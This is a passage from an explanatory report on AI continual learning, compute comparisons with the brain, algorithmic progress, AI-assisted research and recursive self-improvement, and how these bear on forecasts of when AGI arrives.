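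The agents also didn't always keep what they had learned. After Mistral solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task in the next round only 65% of the time. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the feedback they gave was always right. Real customers sometimes complain about correct decisions and fail to notice wrong ones, so a deployed system would have to work out which feedback to trust.

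### Writing experience into the weights

Context and notes work best for experience that somebody can put into words and look up at the right time. Researchers are also trying to transfer what a model learns in context into its weights, much as people are thought to consolidate memories during sleep.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), some of them at ByteDance, developed a method called *Cortex*. Suppose a company wants its assistant to learn a page of new refund rules.

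1. The model reads the page and writes questions for which the rules might matter, such as whether a customer can return an opened box after 20 days.
2. It answers the questions with the page in its window.
3. A copy of the model receives the same questions without the page. Training adjusts the copy until its answers, and its internal activity, resemble those of the model that could see the rules.
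4. The original weights stay fixed during this training. Only a small number of new weights change, and they then become a permanent part of the model.
5. When the next page arrives, the model also rehearses some of its earlier questions. It doesn't need the old pages, because the version from before the new update supplies the answers.

The team measured how much of the benefit of seeing the page remained after the page was removed. If a model scores 20% without the page, 80% with it, and 74% without it after training, it has kept 54 points of the 60-point gain, or 90%.

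In the longest test, a 14-billion-parameter model learned 50 changed facts, one at a time. The test questions included rephrased versions and some that required a further inference. With Cortex, the model had kept 88.9% of the benefit at the end, down only slightly from an average of 91.3% just after it learned each fact. The best of the older editing methods kept 28.5%. The model with Cortex also kept 99.8% of its performance on other material.

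This is good evidence that updating the weights doesn't have to cause catastrophic forgetting, at least over 50 short updates. But people had chosen the facts and checked that none contradicted another, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth learning or revise something it had learned earlier.

Learning from experience was less reliable than learning facts. The team tested models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters on other material, including lessons from an agent's past work. In simulated household tasks, some models did better after training than they had with the lessons in view. In simulated customer service, a 20-billion-parameter model succeeded 60.3% of the time without the lessons and 64.7% with them in view. After training, it succeeded 62.0% of the time with one version of Cortex and 56.3% with another, which was below its score without the lessons.

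The method also makes the model larger. In the 50-fact test, each update added about 740,000 parameters, so after roughly 20,000 updates the additions would be as large as the original model. A developer could slow this growth by adding many facts in each update, but a system that learned for years would eventually have to compress or discard some of its knowledge.

To reduce forgetting, Wang and colleagues instead trained the model to choose which of its layers an update should change. After the 100 passages, this version correctly answered 20.5% of questions about earlier ones, compared with 1.3% for the standard method. A model that had never studied the passages still did better, at 28.2%. Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.1%, so letting the model choose the layers did little to prevent forgetting.

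*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, takes the comparison with sleep further. Some parts of their system change quickly and others slowly. Periodically, the system stops accepting new input, adds weights to a slower part and trains them to reproduce what a faster part has learned, then clears space in the faster part. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material, and reinforcement learning rewards the material that improves its performance. The team tested the first stage, consolidation, on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. It outperformed several rival methods at sorting text into categories when new categories kept arriving.

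All three methods modify transformers trained in the usual way, which fits Khoja and Hiscott's expectation that continual learning needs one standard breakthrough. The results don't yet confirm that expectation, because none of the experiments comes close to months of varied work in which a system must choose its own lessons and some of those lessons turn out to be wrong.

### Finding and fixing mistakes

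A system has to detect errors in its memory before it can correct them. In 2023, language models were bad at this even within a single answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, review their answer and try again, without feedback on whether the first answer was correct. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two.

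Reviewing its answers can easily lower a model's score when most of them are already right. If a model has 95 correct answers out of 100, and its review fixes three of the five mistakes but spoils four correct answers, it ends up with 94. Some earlier studies that found reviews helpful had used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising.

Training has since changed this. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to reward a version of Google's Gemini for improving on its first attempt. Before this training, a second attempt at competition mathematics lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, a second attempt raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers began to re-examine its own steps without being shown how. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore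 out of date for problems with checkable answers, and the improvement came from known methods.

Some of the weakness remained in models without this kind of training. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui found that models often failed to correct an error in their own answer even though they could correct the same error in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models evidently had the ability but didn't use it. Tsui's explanation is that people rarely leave their mistakes and corrections in published text, so models see few examples to imitate.

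Correcting a memory is harder than correcting a calculation. A model can often find a mistake in algebra by redoing the steps, but it can't tell from rereading the note "prices are in cents" that somebody changed the database yesterday. It has to connect a strange result with the old note, replace the note, and reconsider any conclusions it drew from it. The systems in Continual Learning Bench often failed at the first step, even with feedback. This may be partly because a model with relevant experience in view stops making the checks that would show the experience is out of date, as Mirtaheri and colleagues' results suggest.

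Designers can keep some errors out of the memory. Tablan and colleagues' agents were allowed to save a rule only after a conversation had ended and feedback had arrived. If an agent knew only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but was not allowed to guess the right action. These restrictions make the memory safer, but people are supplying some of the judgement the system lacks.

### What commercial products remember

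The memory features that large AI companies have described mostly rely on context and external storage. Since April 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations and a list of saved facts, which the user can view and delete. The two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 also work by managing context. In September 2025, Anthropic released a memory tool for developers that lets Claude create, read and change files between sessions. Anthropic said that using this tool and automatically removing old material from the context window improved performance by 39% on an internal test of long searches. None of these features changes the model's weights.

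The code editor Cursor has gone further with a much narrower model, which suggests the next change as a programmer types. In September 2025 the company said it trained the model by reinforcement learning on whether users accepted its suggestions, and could release an update and collect new data within about two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. A deployed product can therefore keep updating its weights when it handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and each one produces a quick, clear signal. The billing clerk's assistant, however, would have to learn from one customer's complaint about an invoice and remember it only for her company.

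## Whether more compute can supply the missing ideas

AI may be short of both computing power and ideas, because researchers may need a lot of compute to find a good idea or to notice that they have found one. Some people argue that only a better way of learning is missing, since a brain reaches general intelligence with less computation. A billing clerk, for example, can learn from a single complaint, and her brain probably does so with far less computation than developers already use to train large models.

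### How much computation a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many operations per second would be enough to do anything a human brain can do. His preferred method counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and he thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

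Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 operations per second a brain does about 10^24 operations by the age of thirty. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 500 times as many as the brain. The table shows how much this comparison depends on the estimate for the brain.

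| Brain's operations per second | Operations in thirty years | Grok 4's training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as many |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as many |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as many |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | One two-thousandth as many |

Grok 4 comes out ahead for every estimate in the range from Carlsmith's preferred method, but not for the highest estimate overall. He also scaled up from neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire, which gave 10^16 to 10^20. He treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low, and says the science is "very far from settled".

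His estimate also assumes that somebody has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. So the calculation gives us good reason to think that some way of learning reaches human ability with no more compute than developers already use. We can't infer from it how to find that method, or how much compute today's methods would need to reach the same ability.

### The gap in experience

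Models also need far more data than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as much. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that training has become much more data-efficient over the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data.

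Counting only words understates how much data children receive, because they also see. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, a child's eyes deliver about 115 trillion bytes in the first 16,000 waking hours, compared with perhaps 60 trillion bytes in Llama 3's training text. LeCun uses comparisons like this to argue that machines should learn from video. But most of this visual data repeats what the eyes delivered a moment earlier, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so vision probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

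Amodei's explanation was that evolution had already done part of the training. The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have contributed. Human DNA has about 3 billion positions, each with one of four letters, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have supplied anything like a full set of trained weights, though it could have provided some starting structure, some drives and a very good way of learning.

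If so, the reply partly supports the critics, since Sutton says a very good way of learning is missing. It also supports the other side, because evolution produced the method without any insight into the problem, through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. Enough search can therefore replace understanding, but nobody knows how much computation repeating the process would take.

Carlsmith's central estimate lends some support to the other reply, that developers have to train a model only once. On that estimate, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 people's brains perform in their first thirty years. Spread over millions of users, that is less computation per user than one person's brain performs in the same period. This reply works well for skills that many users need, but poorly for the billing clerk's knowledge of a single awkward customer, because the computation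 needed to learn about that customer can't be spread over other users.

Slow learning in training still matters because learning within a context isn't yet reliable. GPT-6 Astra learned well within a context when playing unfamiliar games, but the systems in Continual Learning Bench did so poorly.

### Where better algorithms come from

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much compute a new method saves. A method that reaches the same prediction error as an older one with a tenth of the operations is ten times as efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. This gain seems to reflect a long run of new ideas, which would suggest that researchers can keep making progress without more compute.

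Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind that number. They replaced newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together made the modern transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a common earlier design, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even when they included published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total stayed below 100.

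The missing gains appeared when they trained larger networks. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of a leading model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352 times |
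| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total if every doubling counts equally. Both save more compute as models grow, so a developer with a small budget would have gained much less from them.

This can make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as an old one in small models and 1,000 times as efficient in large ones. A company that adopts the design and then only buys more chips to train larger models will appear to improve its algorithms a hundredfold over the following years, even though it has developed no new ideas.

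The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, points out that the estimates extend the trends over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two big changes still explained most of the gain when they varied the difference between the trends by 25%, but they admit that better-tuned LSTMs might have performed better. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

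The transformer was an idea, but on this account it became so valuable because people trained it with more and more compute. If the next important idea is similar, researchers may need big experiments to recognize it. Hassabis warns that small tests can mislead, and Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also make a good idea look bad. Training a model to reason at length would probably have seemed pointless with GPT-2, and a laboratory that could only afford models of that size might have dropped the idea.

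### Evidence that ideas can be cheap

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that many useful ideas took little compute to develop. He listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that were standard for training a few years ago. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

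Barnett counted only published experiments, and failed attempts may have used much more compute. He also counted only the paper that introduced each idea, not the later work that showed it was worth using in a large model. That probably explains why his results and Gundlach's both seem right. A few people with eight chips could invent the transformer, but it took years of larger training runs to find out how good it was. Barnett also found that the compute behind each idea grew about 2.5 times a year, excluding ideas that needed almost none.

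In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of different years and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combining the best of both made training about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

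Most of the improvement in data came from choosing text more carefully. In 2019 the standard open dataset contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. This work takes skill and a lot of testing, but it isn't the kind of missing idea that critics have in mind.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that Patel and Han's small experiments couldn't show. Careful selection of training text may also help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from less useful text. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, after the transformer was invented, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach's result.

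### How much further compute can grow

If researchers need large experiments, slower growth in compute would slow the search for ideas too. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run possible by 2030. Power was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10^29 operations, while chip supply would allow about 9 × 10^29 and data about 2 × 10^30. The power limit is 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If training compute grows fourfold each year, developers would reach that limit a little over four years after Grok 4's release, around the end of 2029. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula,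 400 times Chinchilla's compute would remove about 60% of the error that training can still reduce.

These are rough estimates, and the one for power could be ten times too high or too low. So far, construction has been fast. The 2024 study projected that single sites would draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking already put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Connecting such a site to the grid, or building power stations beside it, takes years, so companies have to commit to new sites long before they know whether the models will be worth the money.

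Chips depend on a small number of factories that take years to build. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post, predicts that developers will run out of data and have to wait for new factories in 2028–2031, and that progress will then be slower than people expect. Patel and Han point out that most of the text datasets they compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and that selecting more carefully can't go on helping forever. They didn't test synthetic data, which companies already use widely.

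Money may be the hardest limit to overcome. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before, mostly in data centres. If their spending grew at the same rate for four more years, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year. Their spending will therefore have to grow more slowly unless AI brings in enormous revenue by then.

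*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, still considers a few more orders of magnitude of growth possible over the coming years, partly because it counts better algorithms as well as more chips. That seems reasonable, and researchers probably have several more years to test ideas at rapidly increasing scale before further increases become slower and more expensive.

### Whether AI can do the research

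Compute could also produce the missing idea directly, since AI systems might find it themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two finished but unpublished research papers. One was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the same research questions without the answers. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to powerful chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

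The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, said the agent had made "a huge leap" in concluding from a few unsuccessful signals that no signal could work.

The agents' first ideas were close to those of the original authors, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. They tested the ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When an AI reviewer criticized their drafts, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own harness, made nearly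 all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also already chosen their own approach to each question. Newer models may do better. But the agents failed to tell whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too weak, and anyone looking for a new learning method would have to make that judgment. It is especially hard to make if some ideas work only at large scale.

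The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. If their judgement is reliable, developers could use it as a reinforcement learning reward to train agents to do better research. The study couldn't establish that it is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Agents do much better when they can measure whether a change has helped. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated loop that tried about 700 changes to the training of a small model and kept 20. Those 20 changes reduced the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, and they also worked on a model with twice as many layers. According to Gundlach and colleagues, small changes to a network contributed little to past progress compared with the transformer. Choosing better data contributed much more in Patel and Han's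 experiments, and agents could test data choices automatically too. So AI could considerably speed up work on present methods before it can invent a different one.

### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of their work. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim, from *When AI builds itself*, that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. In September 2026, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

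OpenAI says its median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February and about $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says it now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that, among the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully, people had stepped in on more than half.

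These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. A researcher can spend $600 a day on agents and discard most of their output, and code is only one part of finding a better way to train a model. The figures are compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' results, since the agents in that study could handle well-defined tasks and code.

### Whether the process could feed itself

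Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled what happens when better AI helps to produce better AI. They asked when progress would keep accelerating without any further growth in chips or human researchers. The answer depends on two effects. Each discovery changes how easy the next one is, and discoveries usually become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. But each discovery also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find the next one. Progress accelerates by itself if

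a + b × c > 1

When algorithms become 1% more efficient, the rate of new improvements changes by a%, leaving aside any help from AI. The same 1% gain raises AI's capability by c%, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up new improvements by b%. The total effect is a + bc. If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

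To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been 9% per point. Over ten points, gains of 15% would multiply productivity by about 4, and gains of 9% by about 2.4. AI may therefore be speeding up research a good deal, but by these estimates the speed-up still depends on more chips and people.

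The estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Both numbers are too uncertain for the small gap between 9% and 15% to settle the matter.

Several bottlenecks could hold the process back even if AI keeps improving. Agents may remain poor at the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking, in which case human researchers would limit the pace. Experiments and large training runs also need compute, which faster thinking doesn't supply. In the model, AI's economic output pays for more chips. That would help, but factories and power stations would still take time to build.

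Data could be another bottleneck if a model needs millions of examples of every job and companies take years to collect them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Epoch AI's article argues that compute will probably be the stronger constraint, because much past progress came from scaling up a few ideas. It still gives about a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, algorithms and data could improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.

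Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between AI getting better at improving algorithms and AI getting better at most other work. The first can happen without the second. A system might learn to make training use much less compute, because it can measure the result of every change, and still be unable to learn a new customer's preferences from one complaint.

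## How forecasts of AGI's date depend on the answer

Forecasters mostly estimate AGI's date in one of two ways. They can extend a steady growth trend, such as in training compute or the length of task that models complete, to a level that seems high enough. Or they can treat each missing idea as an event that might happen in any year, and estimate the wait. Extending a trend makes sense if known methods are enough, but if they aren't, the trend could continue for years without producing AGI.

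### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast based on compute in a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She asked how much compute a developer would need to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew how much was needed, so she used biology to set a range. It ran from the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations, to all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution, about 10^41.

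She gave most of her weight to anchors in between, which combined the size of a brain-like network with the number of examples it would need. These depended heavily on how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. If feedback takes a day instead of a second, each example takes 86,400 times as much computation. Patel's worry about elections and new companies is a version of this problem.

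Cotra then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when the largest affordable training run would pass each anchor. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough and might require less training on long tasks.

Developers have since passed the lowest anchor by a factor of several hundred without producing AGI. The anchors are also so far apart that, even if training compute grew fourfold every year, it would take 28 years to get from the lowest to the highest. The median therefore depends at least as much on how Cotra weighted the anchors as on any measurement.

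### From 16 hours to a work-year

METR's time horizons are a more direct basis for a forecast, because they measure what models can do. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% success was at least 16 hours of skilled human work. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date of a work-year horizon |
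|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 months | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | Spring 2030 |

Both doubling times come from METR's data. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Forecasters who use the seven-month figure assume that progress will return to its older pace, while those who use the four-month figure assume that the recent pace will last. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for a jump to eight-hour horizons by the summer of 2025, but the jump didn't happen.

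A newer measurement gives almost the same answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work-week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 2,000 would take 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. Horizons would reach 2,000 hours in late spring 2028, counting from Astra's release in September 2026.

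METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its old tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported METR's results from a new set that includes much longer tasks. METR can't easily pay experts to spend months on each task just to time them, so it estimates how long the longest tasks take. If those estimates are off by a factor of two, the forecast shifts by only one doubling time, or about four months.

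The kind of task matters more. Even a model with a work-year horizon would fail half the time at tasks that long, and METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a program can check. An employee with a year in the job has also learned the company's priorities and which colleagues to ask. METR's new tests include some less well-defined work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

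Time horizons vary widely within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, and a third to half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and 5 to 8 hours on the typical ones. The post reports an earlier expectation that the first difference would be only fourfold. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress.

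Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between METR's tasks and real work is larger than this and growing. He relies mainly on internal OpenAI data, some of which also appears in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by the autumn they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

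Toby Ord's half-life formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons. If the shorter tasks take three hours on average, the 50% horizon rose from 1.4 to 2.7 hours. If the longer ones take six hours, it rose from 2.0 to 4.0 hours. In both cases it roughly doubled in about seven months, which matches METR's slower pace rather than its recent one. A four-hour horizon would need nine more doublings to reach a work-year, which at this rate would take until 2032.

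OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If people now hand over harder work, the figures understate progress. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs and serves models. Still, the choice of tasks shifts the forecast date of the same milestone by about four years, more than switching between METR's two doubling times does.

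### If compute grows more slowly

All these dates assume that the causes of past progress will continue, including rapid growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen if compute growth slowed. In its model, a system's time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come from research that also uses compute. Because compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019, the authors derive that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute.

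Suppose compute grows fourfold a year while horizons double every four months. If compute then slows to doubling each year, its exponential growth rate halves, so horizons double every eight months. Seven doublings from March 2026 would take until November 2030 instead of July 2028. Using a projection of OpenAI's compute, the researchers calculated that a one-month horizon at 80% success could arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

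Their model assumes that AI can't keep speeding up its own development without more compute, but recent evidence from Anthropic casts some doubt on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks its staff spent examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

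If that is right, horizons could keep growing quickly for a while even as compute growth slows. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

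### Waiting for ideas

None of these trends includes an explicit chance that an essential idea is missing. A simple way to include one is to assume that useful ideas arrive at random, at a constant average rate, as a shop might receive an average of two phone calls an hour. If r is the number of ideas per year and t the number of years, then:

chance of at least one idea = 1 − e^(−rt)

chance of at least two ideas = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt)

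If ideas arrive once every five years on average, the chance of at least one within four years is 55%, and the chance of at least two is 19%.

The next example combines this with an extrapolation. All its numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that known methods are enough, and suppose that if they are, there is an 80% chance of AGI within four years. If they aren't, AGI needs new ideas and arrives as soon as researchers have found them. The overall chance is then:

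chance of AGI within four years = p × 80% + (1 − p) × chance that the ideas arrive

| Chance that known methods suffice (p) | Two ideas needed, 0.2 a year | Two ideas needed, 0.4 a year | One idea needed, 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | 77% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 51% | 58% |

Two people who disagree only about p could give AGI a 74% and a 25% chance. The table also shows that whether AI speeds up research matters most for people who doubt known methods. Doubling the rate of ideas adds 26 points to their forecast, but only 3 points to the forecast of somebody who already trusts those methods. A critic of language models could therefore expect AGI fairly soon, if the models are good at helping people find a method to replace them.

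Among other things, the example leaves out the year or more of engineering that a new idea would probably need before it produced AGI. Little evidence supports the rate of 0.2. Khoja and Hiscott's examples of major advances, pretrained transformers and reasoning models, are several years apart, which fits a rate of roughly this size, but two events are far too few to estimate it from.

It also isn't clear that AI has doubled the rate of ideas, even if it has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because capability scores can rise through better data and faster engineering. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, according to OpenAI's specialists, the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people. Those working on safety and post-training credited people with all of the main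 ideas. Some pretraining specialists had developed solutions together with the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

In a survey of 101 of the same research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's members, or 30% of its compute, for three months to keep access to the best coding agents. So AI seems to help much more with testing ideas than with coming up with them. Faster testing could still raise the rate in the example, because an idea is useful only once somebody knows it works. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

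### Hassabis, Khoja and Karpathy

Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, the shortest forecast of his career. He was speaking in a Wall Street Journal profile, republished by Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, and he defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In August he had moved from running Google DeepMind to chairing it and become Alphabet's chief scientist. Exame (2026) reports that he also described a variant of his Einstein test, in which a system would have to make Einstein's 1905 discoveries using only what people knew by 1901.

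In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. The midpoint of that range is mid-2033, and that of his new range is spring 2029, so his central date moved four years closer in ten months. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, which is a reason not to read the dates too literally.

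He gives such dates while listing continual learning, long-term reasoning and consistency as unsolved, and the simple model shows how quickly he would have to expect any missing ideas to arrive. In April 2026, he put the odds that one or two big ideas were missing at about 50-50 and also thought AGI within five years was very likely, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Suppose "very likely" means 80%. Even if AGI were certain within five years when known methods are enough, the missing ideas would need a 60% chance of arriving in time. That requires about 0.18 ideas a year if one is missing, and 0.4 a year if two are.

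These rates aren't absurd, given how many people now work on memory and continual learning. So his list and forecast are compatible, but only if he expects the ideas to come quickly. His shorter forecast in October implies that he has become more confident in known methods, expects the missing ideas sooner, or both.

Adam Khoja gave a more precise forecast in October 2025, with a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues built the score from ten human abilities. Memory storage is worth ten points, so a model must earn more than half of them to pass 95%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps, so the forecast largely depends on one breakthrough in continual learning.

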